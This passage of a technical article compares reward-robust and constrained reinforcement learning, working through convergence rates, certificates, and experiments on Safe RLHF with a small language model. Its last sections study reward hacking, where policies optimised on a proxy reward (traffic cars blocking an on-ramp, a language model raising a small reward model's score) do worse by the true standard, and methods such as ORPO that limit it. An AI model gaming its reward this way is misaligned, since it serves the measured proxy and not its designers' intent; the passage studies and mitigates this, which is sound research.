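This equals 0.25 when ξ = 0.6 + 1.10ω. The constraint still holds exactly, and the regularisation changes the multiplier but not the policy. In a larger problem, the entropy term would usually reduce the reward somewhat. A small ω keeps this loss small but makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. With ω = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in ξ changes p by about 0.02. With ω = 0.001, an error of +0.01 reduces p almost to zero.

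Their basic method needs a number of policy gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below ε. Shrinking the multipliers slightly at every step, which is the same as subtracting (μ/2)ξ² for the adversary, improves this to 1/ε². Both versions solve an RL problem accurately between multiplier updates. The practical version takes just a few policy steps there, and after an accurate solution of the first such problem it has these rates:

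| Policy steps per multiplier update | Evaluations needed | Size at ε = 0.01, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 316,000 |
| 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 56,000 |
| enough for an accurate solution | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Without the accurate start, one step per update gives a rate of 1/ε⁵. Earlier results were slower or relied on stronger assumptions. Lu and colleagues report that *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) has a rate of 1/ε⁶ for a single constraint and assumes that runs can start in every state. The new results drop that assumption and allow several constraints, but they are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the methods differ this much in practice.

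*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows why regularisation stops the circling. With step size η and regularisation weight μ, the distance to the regularised solution is multiplied by 1 − ημ at each step, up to an error of order η/μ. If η = 0.001 and μ = 0.1, each step reduces the distance by 0.01%, and the remaining error is about 0.01 times a constant that may be large. A smaller μ brings the regularised solution closer to the true one, but it slows the contraction, and it also raises the error unless η shrinks even faster.

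### Utilities that are not concave for the adversary

Without concavity in ξ, the inner loop of Algorithm 1 can stop at the wrong label. In the exploration example with the uncertain feature w, the agent maximises the lower of w²p and 1−p, and the robust choice is p = 0.8. If p = 0.7 and the adversary starts at w = 1, the lower value is 1−p, which doesn't depend on w. The adversary therefore has zero gradient and stays at w = 1 instead of moving to the worst case, w = 0.5. The agent then lowers p, moving away from 0.8.

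For such utilities Liu and colleagues propose Algorithm 2. Each round fixes the current pair (θₖ,ξₖ) as an anchor and approximately solves

min_θ max_ξ f_ξ(λ_θ) + (σ/2)‖θ − θₖ‖² − (σ/2)‖ξ − ξₖ‖².

The two added terms, called proximal terms, penalise each player for moving away from the anchor. If σ is large enough, the problem is strongly convex for the agent and strongly concave for the adversary, so it has a single solution. The anchor then moves to that solution, much as the centre moved in the method of multipliers.

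The inner loop takes extragradient steps, in which both players make a trial move, compute their gradients there, then return to their starting points and move along those gradients. Each player therefore reacts to where the other is heading. In the circling example above, an extragradient step of size 0.1 reduces the distance to the solution by 0.5%, whereas a simultaneous step increases it by 0.5%. After 100 extragradient steps the distance is 0.06, without any regularisation or averaging. This part of Algorithm 2 would be useful for constrained RL, although the paper uses it only for nonconcave utilities.

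Accurate solutions of the separate rounds don't stop the anchors themselves from circling. To exclude this, Theorem 3 assumes the Minty condition, that some fixed pair (θ*,ξ*) satisfies

⟨∇_θ f_ξ(λ_θ), θ − θ*⟩ − ⟨∇_ξ f_ξ(λ_θ), ξ − ξ*⟩ ≥ 0

for every θ and ξ. In words, the joint step of the two players never points away from (θ*,ξ*). Under this condition, the expected squared gradients of both players, at a randomly chosen round, are at most of order (log K)/K after K rounds.

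Comparing this rate with the slower 1/√K reported for the easier concave case is misleading, because Theorem 2 could have reached 1/K with a constant step size and doesn't assume the Minty condition. This rate is also in terms of outer rounds only. The number of sampled runs per gradient must grow as k², so round 1,000 needs a million times as many as round 1, and the total number of runs over K rounds grows at least as K³.

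Liu and colleagues call the Minty condition standard, and it holds for convex-concave problems written in terms of λ. In the two-action constrained problem with p as the parameter, the left side is zero everywhere, so the condition holds. With the usual parameterisation, p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), the condition fails. Only a stationary pair can satisfy it, and the only stationary pair here is the solution, θ* = −1.10 and ξ* = 0.6. For that pair, the left side is about −0.015 at θ = 0 and ξ = 0. The violation is slight and the algorithm may still converge, but Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee it.

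The condition also fails in the small exploration example, by a wider margin. At p = 0.6 and w = 1, the agent's step lowers p and the adversary doesn't move, so p* can be at most 0.6. At p = 0.7 and w = 0.5, the agent's step raises p and the adversary is already at the bottom of its range, so p* must be at least 0.7. No pair satisfies both bounds. The theorem also assumes smooth utilities, but a smallest eigenvalue has a kink wherever the two lowest eigenvalues are equal, as they are at the optimum, where both are 0.2.

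In this example, relabelling the adversary's choices works better than stabilising the algorithm. Instead of choosing a value for w, the adversary can choose a probability q for the first of the two equivalent reward functions, (0.25, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's reward becomes 0.25pq + (1−p)(1−q), which is linear in each player's choice. The Minty condition then holds, and the solution is p = q = 0.8.

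## What each case guarantees, and how the guarantee can fail

Suppose the designer has solved the robust problem exactly. In reward-robust RL, if the true reward function R belongs to ℛ, a policy with occupancy measure λ satisfies

⟨R,λ⟩ ≥ min_(R′∈ℛ) ⟨R′,λ⟩,

and the robust policy has the highest right-hand side of all policies. In constrained RL, the solution satisfies

⟨c_k,λ⟩ ≤ τ_k for every k,

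and no other policy that meets these limits has a lower main cost ⟨c₀,λ⟩. So reward-robust RL makes a promise about every reward function in a set, while constrained RL makes one about a single reward and a single list of costs, which the designer assumes to be correct.

Both guarantees apply to expected values. In the two-action example with the limit 0.25, the policy that chooses a with probability 0.25 at every step has an expected cost of exactly 0.25. But with γ = 0.9, the discounted average cost of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a run that costs 0.35 is not unusual. If the agent instead chooses a with probability 0.25 at the first step and then repeats whichever action it chose, a quarter of its runs cost 1. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of 0.25 implies that at most half of the runs cost 0.5 or more, but this is a weak assurance for a safety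 limit.

The reward-robust guarantee also assumes that one member of ℛ applies for the whole run. Gadot and colleagues write that a robust agent can handle rewards that vary arbitrarily over time within the set, which is true for s-rectangular sets but not for coupled ones. Suppose the agent alternates between two states, starting in the first. Each state has a nominal reward of 1, and at most one of the two rewards is really 0. With γ = 0.9, the first state gets 53% of the discounted visits, so the worst fixed reward function leaves a return of 0.47. If the reward function can change at every step, the zero can always fall on the state the agent is in, and the return is 0, even though the reward function at each step belongs to ℛ. The worst case over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains ℛ is a bound that holds under such changes. It is too cautious only when the reward stays fixed.

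### Checking a policy without solving the problem

The reward-robust inequality holds for every policy, so a designer can use it to certify a policy obtained by another method. For a norm ball, the designer needs only the policy's nominal return and the penalty d‖λ‖_q. For example, the policy p = 0.25 has a nominal return of 0.55 and ‖λ‖₂ ≈ 0.79, so its guaranteed return against a Euclidean ball of radius 1 is at least −0.24. This guarantee is valid, though much lower than the robust policy's 0.06.

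The designer can also turn the calculation around and ask how large an error a policy can withstand. If any return of at least 0.2 is acceptable, a policy tolerates every Euclidean error up to

(0.2 + 0.6p) / √(p² + (1−p)²).

This is 0.44 for p = 0.25 and 0.80 for p = 1, with a maximum of 0.825 at p = 0.8. The designer then has to specify an acceptable return instead of a radius, which is often easier.

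In practice, λ is estimated from sampled runs. Liu and colleagues show that with m runs of length H, the expected squared error of the estimated occupancy measure is at most 1/m + γ^(2H). With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 runs of 100 steps, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.01. For the ball of radius 1, this makes the certified return uncertain by about 0.02.

For general utilities, the closed-form worst label is only approximate, so evaluating the utility at that label can understate the worst case. Liu and colleagues bound the shortfall for a Euclidean ball by L_ξd₀²/2, where L_ξ limits how fast the gradient in ξ changes. Their proof also uses the fact that if f is concave in ξ, its tangent at the centre of the ball is never below f. The tangent's highest value over the ball is therefore a valid upper bound on the worst-case cost, and a certificate should report this value.

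In constrained RL, certifying that a policy is feasible requires evaluating its K expected costs. Showing that it is also nearly optimal requires solving an ordinary RL problem with a fixed multiplier ξ, whose optimal value is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. In the example, p = 0.2 has cost 0.2 and reward 0.52. The upper bound is 0.625 with ξ = 0.5 and 0.55 with ξ = 0.6, so p = 0.2 is within 0.03 of the best feasible reward.

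The exact solution p = 0.25 is harder to certify than p = 0.2 because its cost equals the limit, so even the slightest sampling error leaves it unclear whether the solution meets the limit. A designer who needs a certificate has to target a lower cost, and targeting 0.22 reduces the reward by 0.018.

### Enlarging the set

For a Euclidean ball of radius d ≥ 0.6 around the nominal reward, the robust policy in the two-action example is

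p = ½ + ½√(0.18/(d² − 0.18)).

This gives p = 1 at d = 0.6, p ≈ 0.73 at d = 1, 0.61 at d = 2 and 0.54 at d = 5. As d grows, p keeps falling toward ½ but never reaches it. Over the same four radii, the guarantee falls from 0.4 to 0.06, −0.68 and −2.82. Setting the radius too large also lowers the return if the nominal reward is right, since the policy for d = 5 then earns 0.73 instead of the available 1.

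With multipliers between 0 and C, every C above 0.6 gives p = 0.25 and a reward of 0.55. A policy that meets the limit has its worst case at ξ = 0 for any C, so a larger C only increases the penalty on policies the agent had already rejected. A larger reward ball gives the adversary new options against every policy, including the current best one. The designer therefore needs a substantive reason for the choice of radius d, but can use any sufficiently large C.

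### Nearly optimal policies

Algorithms stop before they reach the exact solution. In reward-robust RL, if a policy's worst-case return is within ε of the best possible worst-case return, the return it guarantees is at most ε lower than the exact solution's.

In constrained RL, part of the error can turn into a violation. Let Ξ contain all non-negative multiplier vectors whose entries sum to at most C, and let v be the policy's largest violation, or zero if it meets every limit. The worst case of the policy is ⟨c₀,λ⟩ + Cv, so being within ε of the optimum P* means

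⟨c₀,λ⟩ + Cv ≤ P* + ε.

Breaking the limits can lower the main cost, but only so far. Strong duality gives

⟨c₀,λ⟩ ≥ P* − ‖ξ*‖₁v,

where ‖ξ*‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) states this step as a separate lemma for one constraint. Substituting it into the previous inequality gives (C − ‖ξ*‖₁)v ≤ ε, and hence, if C exceeds ‖ξ*‖₁,

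v ≤ ε / (C − ‖ξ*‖₁).

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, prove the bound for a single constraint. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) has a version for several constraints with separate weights. If each weight exceeds its optimal multiplier by at least B, the violations add up to at most ε/B.

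In the two-action example with C = 1, the bound is ε/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5ε. This matches the envelope, which equals −0.55 + 0.4(p − 0.25) above the limit, so a violation of v raises it by exactly 0.4v. An error of ε = 0.02 therefore allows any p from 0.217 to 0.30. At the lower end, the agent loses 0.02 of reward but satisfies the constraint.

At p = 0.30 the envelope gives a return of 0.53, while the actual reward is 0.58 and the cost is over the limit by 0.05. For a policy that meets the limit, the envelope equals the reward, because the worst-case multiplier is zero. The penalized return also equals the reward when the optimal policy is evaluated with the optimal multipliers instead of the worst-case ones. By a lemma in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), each multiplier is then zero or its constraint is tight, so the penalty terms vanish.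 But if the policy breaks a limit, a designer who reads the envelope as the reward will underestimate the reward and may miss the violation.

For a fixed amount of computation, ε grows with C, so a very large C is less useful than the bound makes it seem. With a multiplier of up to C, the agent's combined costs can be about 1 + C times the original costs, so it must take smaller steps. Jain and colleagues scale the policy's step size by 1/(1 + U), where U is their name for the cap. The effect of approximation errors also grows. In *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021), the bound on lost reward multiplies the approximation error by the largest multiplier.

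The saddle-gap bound for small known environments shows how the two effects combine in the example. After 10,000 rounds it gives:

| Cap C | Bound on lost reward (ε) | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.022 |

Raising the cap from 0.7 to 2 reduces the violation bound by about 90% but increases the bound on lost reward by about half. Beyond that, ε grows almost as fast as C − ‖ξ*‖₁, so the violation bound levels off while the bound on lost reward keeps growing. The last row uses the cap from Jain and colleagues' rule. They first solve an ordinary RL problem to find the largest slack any policy can achieve, which is 0.25 here, then set the cap to twice the resulting bound on the multiplier. The rule is safe and doesn't require the designer to know a feasible policy beforehand, but in this example a cap of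 2 would be better.

Jain and colleagues bound the violation averaged over all the policies the algorithm produces, and so does *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). Both take the average before discarding negative values, so slack in one round can cancel a violation in another. Like most guarantees for primal-dual methods, these bounds do not cover the last policy.

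### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose action b costs 0.3 instead of 0, while a still costs 1 and the limit is still 0.25. No policy meets the limit. With unbounded multipliers the problem has no finite value, and an algorithm shows this because the multiplier keeps rising. With multipliers between 0 and C, the envelope is

−(0.4 + 0.6p) + C(0.05 + 0.7p),

which has a minimum for every C. With C = 1 the agent chooses p = 0 and exceeds the limit by 0.05, the least that is possible. With C = 0.8 it chooses p = 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.75. In both cases the objective settles at an ordinary-looking number, −0.35 or −0.40, and the algorithm returns a policy without any warning.

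Slater's condition excludes this situation, but the algorithm doesn't check the condition. A multiplier that stays at its cap is a useful hint, although the same thing happens in a feasible problem if the cap is too small. A better test is to solve

min_λ max_k (⟨c_k,λ⟩ − τ_k)

first. If the result is positive, the limits are infeasible. This is itself a worst case over K cost functions, so in a small known environment the linear program for reward-robust RL solves it. With one constraint it is just ordinary RL with the cost as the objective, and the slack calculation of Jain and colleagues already includes it.

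Reward-robust RL does not have this problem. Every policy has a worst-case return, and if the set is so harsh that no policy does acceptably well, this is evident from the low guaranteed return, such as −0.68 at radius 2.

### When the truth lies outside the set

If the true reward function differs from some member of ℛ by at most e in every entry, the expected reward is at least the guaranteed value minus e, because the entries of λ are non-negative and sum to one. Likewise, if every entry of a cost is wrong by at most e, the true expected cost is at most τ + e. For discounted totals, the error in each bound becomes e/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1.

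The bound can be exact. In the earlier case where b's reward turned out to be −1 instead of 0.4, the policy p = 0 lost 1.4, which equals the entrywise error. Often the loss is smaller, because each error counts in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair. When a's cost is 1.2 instead of 1, the bound for p = 0.25 is 0.45, while the actual cost is 0.30.

Although the arithmetic is the same, small errors are more likely to break the constrained guarantee. The true reward is rarely the worst one in the set, so a reward-robust policy usually earns more than its guarantee, and a small error is less likely to push it below. A constrained policy usually meets at least one limit exactly, since otherwise the limits would not have affected it. If the estimate of the limited cost is even slightly too low, on average over the agent's visits, the policy violates that limit.

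An error in the main reward does not affect which policies are feasible, but it can mislead the agent about which of them is best. If the error is at most e per entry, the agent overrates its own policy by at most e and underrates the best alternative by at most e, so it loses at most 2e. All of these bounds require λ to stay fixed, so neither guarantee applies if the transition rule changes, because λ then changes too. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) points out that an early method for this case protected either the reward or the cost against the worst dynamics, but not both.

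### What a stationary point certifies

The violation bound depends on ε, which is how far the envelope is above its lowest value. But for policy gradients, Liu and colleagues' theorems bound the size of a gradient, and a small gradient does not imply a small ε.

In the constrained example with C = 1 and p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), the gradient of the envelope with respect to θ is 0.4p(1−p) when the cost is above the limit. At p = 0.999 this is about 0.0004, and its square, the quantity in the theorems, is about 0.00000016. Yet the policy exceeds the cost limit by 0.749. The same thing happens in reward-robust RL with a Euclidean ball of radius 1. At p = 0.001 the gradient is only about 0.0016, but the worst-case return is −0.60, compared with the 0.06 that the best policy guarantees.

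In these examples gradient descent would eventually move on, but with more than one state it may be stuck permanently. In the earlier example, the agent moves to a second state with probability x and takes a certain action there with probability y, so the action's occupancy is proportional to xy. Suppose the only requirement is that xy be at least ½. At x = y = 0, the derivatives of xy with respect to x and y are both zero, so the agent's gradient is zero whatever the multiplier is. The multiplier rises to its cap and stays there. This point is exactly stationary for both players, yet the violation is as large as possible.

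Stationarity implies more when the agent can move λ towards a better occupancy measure by a moderate change in θ. In the two-action example, convexity of the envelope in p gives

ε ≤ |gradient| · |p − 0.25| / (p(1−p)).

If the designer restricts θ to values between −5 and 5, 1/(p(1−p)) is at most about 150. A gradient of 0.0001 then implies ε ≤ 0.011 and, with C = 1, a violation of at most 0.028. With several states, converting a small gradient into a bound on ε also requires that runs reach every relevant state often enough, a condition that fails at x = y = 0. In a small known environment, the designer can avoid this conversion by optimising over λ directly, where the saddle gap bounds ε.

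Jain and colleagues instead prove a theorem that holds for any representation of the policy, but its bounds contain the policy's regret, a running total of how much better the optimal policy's actions looked than the agent's own. They show that the average regret vanishes when the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair, and, up to an approximation error, when values are nearly linear in known features. Nobody has such a result for neural networks in general. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies several agents under shared constraints, assumes rather than proves in its violation analysis that each policy update comes within a fixed error of the global maximum of the Lagrangian, which a stationarity theorem cannot guarantee.

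For a large network, the practical approach is to evaluate the final policy on fresh runs. Regardless of how training went, we can use these runs to estimate the policy's expected costs and, for many reward sets, its worst-case return. We usually still don't know whether a much better policy exists, because finding out would require a global best response.

### The same disturbances, side by side

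The table compares two policies for the two-action example. The policy p ≈ 0.73 is optimal for a Euclidean reward ball of radius 1 and guarantees a return of 0.06. The policy p = 0.25 is optimal for the nominal reward under a cost limit of 0.25, with multipliers between 0 and 1. In the first row, the constrained policy earns more than the reward-robust one, because a policy with a better worst case can still earn less under some reward functions.

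| Disturbance | Reward-robust policy, p ≈ 0.73 | Constrained policy, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| a's reward is 0.1 instead of 1 (inside the ball) | Earns 0.18; guarantee holds | Earns 0.325 and meets the limit, but p = 0 would earn 0.4 |
| Both rewards are lower by 1 (outside the ball) | Earns −0.16; guarantee fails | Earns −0.45, meets the limit and is still the best feasible policy |
| a's cost is 1.2 instead of 1 | Return unchanged; no promise about cost | Cost is 0.30; limit fails |
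| One run instead of the expectation | Can earn less than 0.06 | Can cost more than 0.25 |
| Solution within ε = 0.02 of the optimum | Guarantee is at least 0.04 | Cost can reach 0.30 |
| Set twice as large | p moves to 0.61; guarantee falls to −0.68 | p stays at 0.25 |
| No acceptable policy exists | The low guarantee shows it | The algorithm returns an infeasible policy without warning |
| Different transitions, in a larger problem | No guarantee | No guarantee |

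## Experiments with language models and small control problems

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses from a language model, and a second model is trained on these comparisons to score responses. RL then tunes the language model to raise its scores. If each prompt is a state and each complete response is an action, an episode lasts one step, and the occupancy measure is λ(x,y) = ρ(x)π(y|x), where ρ(x) is the frequency of prompt x. This measure is linear in the response probabilities, so the only remaining nonconvexity comes from how the network's weights determine those probabilities. The model doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so a penalty on concentrated visits can only spread probability over different responses to the same prompt.

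### Human feedback as a limit or as a set

Dai and co-authors introduced the constrained form of RLHF in 2023 as Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness with a reward r(x,y) and harmfulness with a separate cost c(x,y). It tunes the model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold d.

Work on reward sets began soon afterwards. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan et al., 2024) represents uncertainty about one true reward with an ensemble of reward models, and balances ordinary performance against the worst case over that uncertainty set. MaxMin-RLHF, from the same year, learns rewards for groups of people with different preferences and maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group. Its reward set represents several interested parties, like the three judges of the welding robot.

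Adding a harmlessness score to the reward set does not reproduce the constraint. In the two-action example, let a be a full answer to a risky question and b a cautious one. Helpfulness is 0.4 + 0.6p and harmlessness is −p. Harmlessness is always the lower score, so the worst-case agent maximizes it by never giving the full answer. If the designer adds 1 to every harmlessness score, the agent instead chooses p = 0.375, where the two scores are equal. A cost limit of 0.25 gives p = 0.25 as before, and adding the same constant to the cost and the limit does not change this.

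### Tuning a small model under a cost limit

Liu and colleagues test Algorithm 1, their method with an inner loop for the adversary, on the Safe RLHF objective. They tune Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, on PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Two models about a hundred times larger supply the reward and the cost, and the limit on the average cost is 0. The multiplier ξ stays between 0 and an unreported cap ξ_max.

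In each round, the language model writes eight responses to each prompt in a batch. The average cost Ĉ of these responses determines the adversary's step,

ξ ← clip(ξ + 0.5(Ĉ − 0), 0, ξ_max),

which the algorithm repeats ten times. The agent then takes one PPO update with the reward r − ξc. Training lasts up to 20,000 steps, and the results cover five random seeds.

The ten inner steps use the same Ĉ, so together they equal a single step of size 5. An average cost of 0.2 therefore raises the multiplier by 1 in one round, unless the multiplier reaches its cap first. This makes Algorithm 1 in this experiment the familiar primal-dual method with a large multiplier step. The experiment illustrates how the common form includes constrained RL, but it doesn't test anything the common form adds.

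For this run, the paper reports only the objective −R + ξC on a separate evaluation batch, where R and C are the average reward and cost. This objective falls steadily and then levels off. The paper doesn't report the average cost, the multiplier or a comparison with another method, so readers can't tell whether the tuned model meets the limit. If the cap is too small, the objective can fall while the policy moves past the limit, as in the two-action example with a cap of 0.5.

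Even an average cost of 0 would be weak evidence of safety, because nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. The evaluation also uses the same reward and cost models as training, so it can't detect responses that exploit errors in those models.

The run does not confirm the convergence theorem either, because the theorem doesn't cover linear utilities. The theorem also concerns plain gradient steps and the gradient of the robust envelope, while the experiment uses PPO and reports the objective at the current multiplier.

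The training settings also include a KL coefficient that starts at 0.2 and adapts during training. In RLHF, such a coefficient normally sets the penalty for moving the tuned model away from the original one. Brekelmans and co-authors showed that, with a fixed coefficient, this penalty is itself a worst case over reward functions. So the experiment probably already combines a cost limit with a reward set, but the reported objective leaves out the KL term and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

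### Exploring with features that may drift

The second experiment tests Algorithm 2, which adds proximal terms and extragradient steps, on the exploration problem with uncertain features. The environment has 10 states, 5 actions, random transitions and γ = 0.95. Each state-action pair has a random base feature vector ψ with 20 entries, and a 10 × 20 matrix W turns it into the features the agent should cover. The agent maximises the smallest eigenvalue of

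W M(λ) Wᵀ, where M(λ) = Σ λ(s,a) ψ(s,a)ψ(s,a)ᵀ,

and the adversary picks W to make this eigenvalue small. The nominal W keeps the first ten base features and drops the rest. The adversary may choose any W within distance 1 of it, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

Liu and colleagues run 300 outer rounds of six inner steps each, again over five seeds. They track the objective and the gradient norm for each of the two players in the stabilised problem that each round solves. All three fall and then level off, which they take as consistent with their theorem.

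However, a radius of 1 makes the problem degenerate. Each row of the nominal W contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so the adversary can erase a row by making a change of size exactly 1. W M Wᵀ then has a row of zeros, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0 for every policy. No eigenvalue of this matrix can be negative, so 0 is the worst case. Every policy is therefore optimal in the exact robust problem, including one that explores very badly. (The printed set excludes its boundary, so strictly the adversary can only get as close to 0 as it likes.)

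The reported curve also implies that the algorithm didn't find this worst case. As a cost, the objective is minus the smallest eigenvalue, so it starts at or below 0. If it then falls, it ends below 0, but the worst-case cost for the final policy is 0, so the adversary must have settled on a W that was easier for the agent.

This problem can't be detected from the gradient norms, because both players' gradients are zero at the erased row whatever the policy is. The smallest eigenvalue is minimized over W there, and its derivative with respect to λ is also zero. A smaller radius would give a meaningful optimization problem. With radius 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue would always be at least a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of M(λ), which is positive here because the policy visits all 50 pairs and the random features span the space.

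The measured gradients also belong to the stabilised problem, whose solution becomes the next anchor. To bound the gradients of the original problem, one has to add σ times the distance the anchor moves. The experiment uses σ = 1.5, so a movement of 0.1 would add 0.15 to the bound, but the paper doesn't report how far the anchor moves. The experiment also keeps the number of sampled runs at 256 per batch, while Theorem 3 requires it to grow with the square of the round number.

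One could test robustness by training one policy with the adversary and another with the nominal W, then comparing their smallest eigenvalues under new matrices from the set. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test, so neither of their experiments measures performance under a changed utility.

### Proxies that track the true reward on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure performance under a reward that the agent never sees in training. They study reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to worse behaviour by the designer's true standard. In one of their tasks, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speed goes with shorter commutes in normal driving, but the optimised cars block a highway on-ramp, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

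A ball around the proxy describes this badly, because the proxy and the true reward may differ hugely in rare situations. Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume a known base policy, such as ordinary driving, and require the two rewards to have a correlation r > 0 over the state-action pairs that this policy visits. If the base policy rarely visits a pair, the correlation barely constrains the pair's true reward. They say hacking occurs when the optimised policy gets less true reward than the base policy.

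Let λ₀ be the occupancy measure of the base policy. The χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ_(s,a) λ₀(s,a) (λ(s,a)/λ₀(s,a) − 1)²,

measures how far the agent's visits have moved from λ₀, and it is especially large when the agent often visits pairs that were rare before. Let m be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under λ₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

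(1/r)(m − √((1−r²)χ²)).

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². It estimates the ratio λ/λ₀ with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell apart the two policies' state-action pairs.

They compare ORPO with a KL penalty on action probabilities, the usual choice in RLHF. In the language model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds:

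| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

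Training on the proxy alone was harmful in every task. In the language model row, optimising the smaller reward model's score lowered the larger reward model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, so a converging objective is poor evidence of a better model.

In the tomato-watering grid, the χ² penalty on visits even beat training on the true reward. In insulin dosing, it recovered 86% of the difference between the base policy and training on the true reward. The KL penalty on actions recovered none of it, because slightly smaller doses add up over time and take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In a one-step problem like RLHF, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, so the RLHF comparison is only between χ² and KL. The difference of 0.13 is small compared with the KL method's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds.

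In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty recovered only 11% of the difference. The proxy there omits the political cost of restrictions, and staying close to the base policy can't do much about a cost that the proxy leaves out. The numbers for all the penalties are also favourable, because the table uses the best coefficient for each, and picking it requires the true reward.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

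ORPO maximises a lower bound. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) computes the exact worst case over every reward function with correlation r to the proxy. This makes the problem reward-robust RL in the sense of Proposition 1, with a set of reward functions that depends on a base policy.

They use Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument is shorter. Rescale the proxy and the candidate rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under λ₀. Every candidate is then

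R = rP + √(1−r²) N,

where P is the proxy and N is some function with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P. The change in visits, λ/λ₀ − 1, has length √χ² if squared entries are weighted by λ₀. Its component along P has length |m|, so by Pythagoras the rest has length √(χ² − m²). The adversary does the most damage by pointing N directly against this rest, which gives

min_R ⟨R,λ⟩ = rm − √(1−r²) √(χ² − m²).

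The base policy earns 0 under every candidate reward, so the worst-case return is the guaranteed gain over the base policy. Fixing the standard deviation at exactly 1 makes the set of candidates a sphere, which isn't convex, but filling in the sphere leaves the worst case unchanged because the return is linear in R. The set is bounded only if the base policy visits every state-action pair. Otherwise the adversary can assign an arbitrarily low reward to an unvisited pair.

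No N exists with two actions, so the two-action example can't be used here. This example has one state and three actions, which the base policy chooses with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and r = 0.8.

| Policy | Action probabilities | Proxy gain m | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for the proxy | 0, 0, 1 | 2.87 | −3.42 |
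| ORPO | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Exact worst case | 0, 0.96, 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

Both robust policies avoid the first action and use the rare third action only a few percent of the time. The exact method's guarantee is necessarily better, but the difference is small. Both formulas are positive for the same policies, those with m > √((1−r²)χ²). ORPO's worst-case guarantee can be weak in size, as Liu, Sun and Zheng say, but the exact formula does not certify any additional policy as free of reward hacking.

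The experiments use the same five tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues, with five seeds. A linear variant assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, while the true reward has commute time in place of speed. With this variant, the designer can see from the adversary's weights which feature the policy is most vulnerable to.

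The exact method had the highest worst-case return in the tasks reported together (traffic, pandemic, insulin and the language model) and was competitive on the true reward. The linear variant did best when the adversary had to use the known features, but did less well when the evaluation used features absent from training. In the language model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only a little over the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than the exact method.

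Part of the advantage over ORPO came from better estimation. When the researchers trained ORPO's discriminator for longer, its worst-case return improved and it spent less time on pairs that the base policy never visits. They exclude runs with such pairs from the worst-case return and report the visits separately, so the worst-case figures omit the behaviour for which the correlation gives no protection.

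Another weakness is how the researchers chose the correlation r. In each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But for any policy with a positive proxy gain, the formula above increases with r, so this method favors assuming a higher correlation and doesn't estimate the true one.

A second evaluation is more informative because it tests more than the training objective, though the rewards still come from the assumed family. It fixes the trained policies, draws 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations, and records the mean and variance of the returns. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the exact method had the highest mean and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

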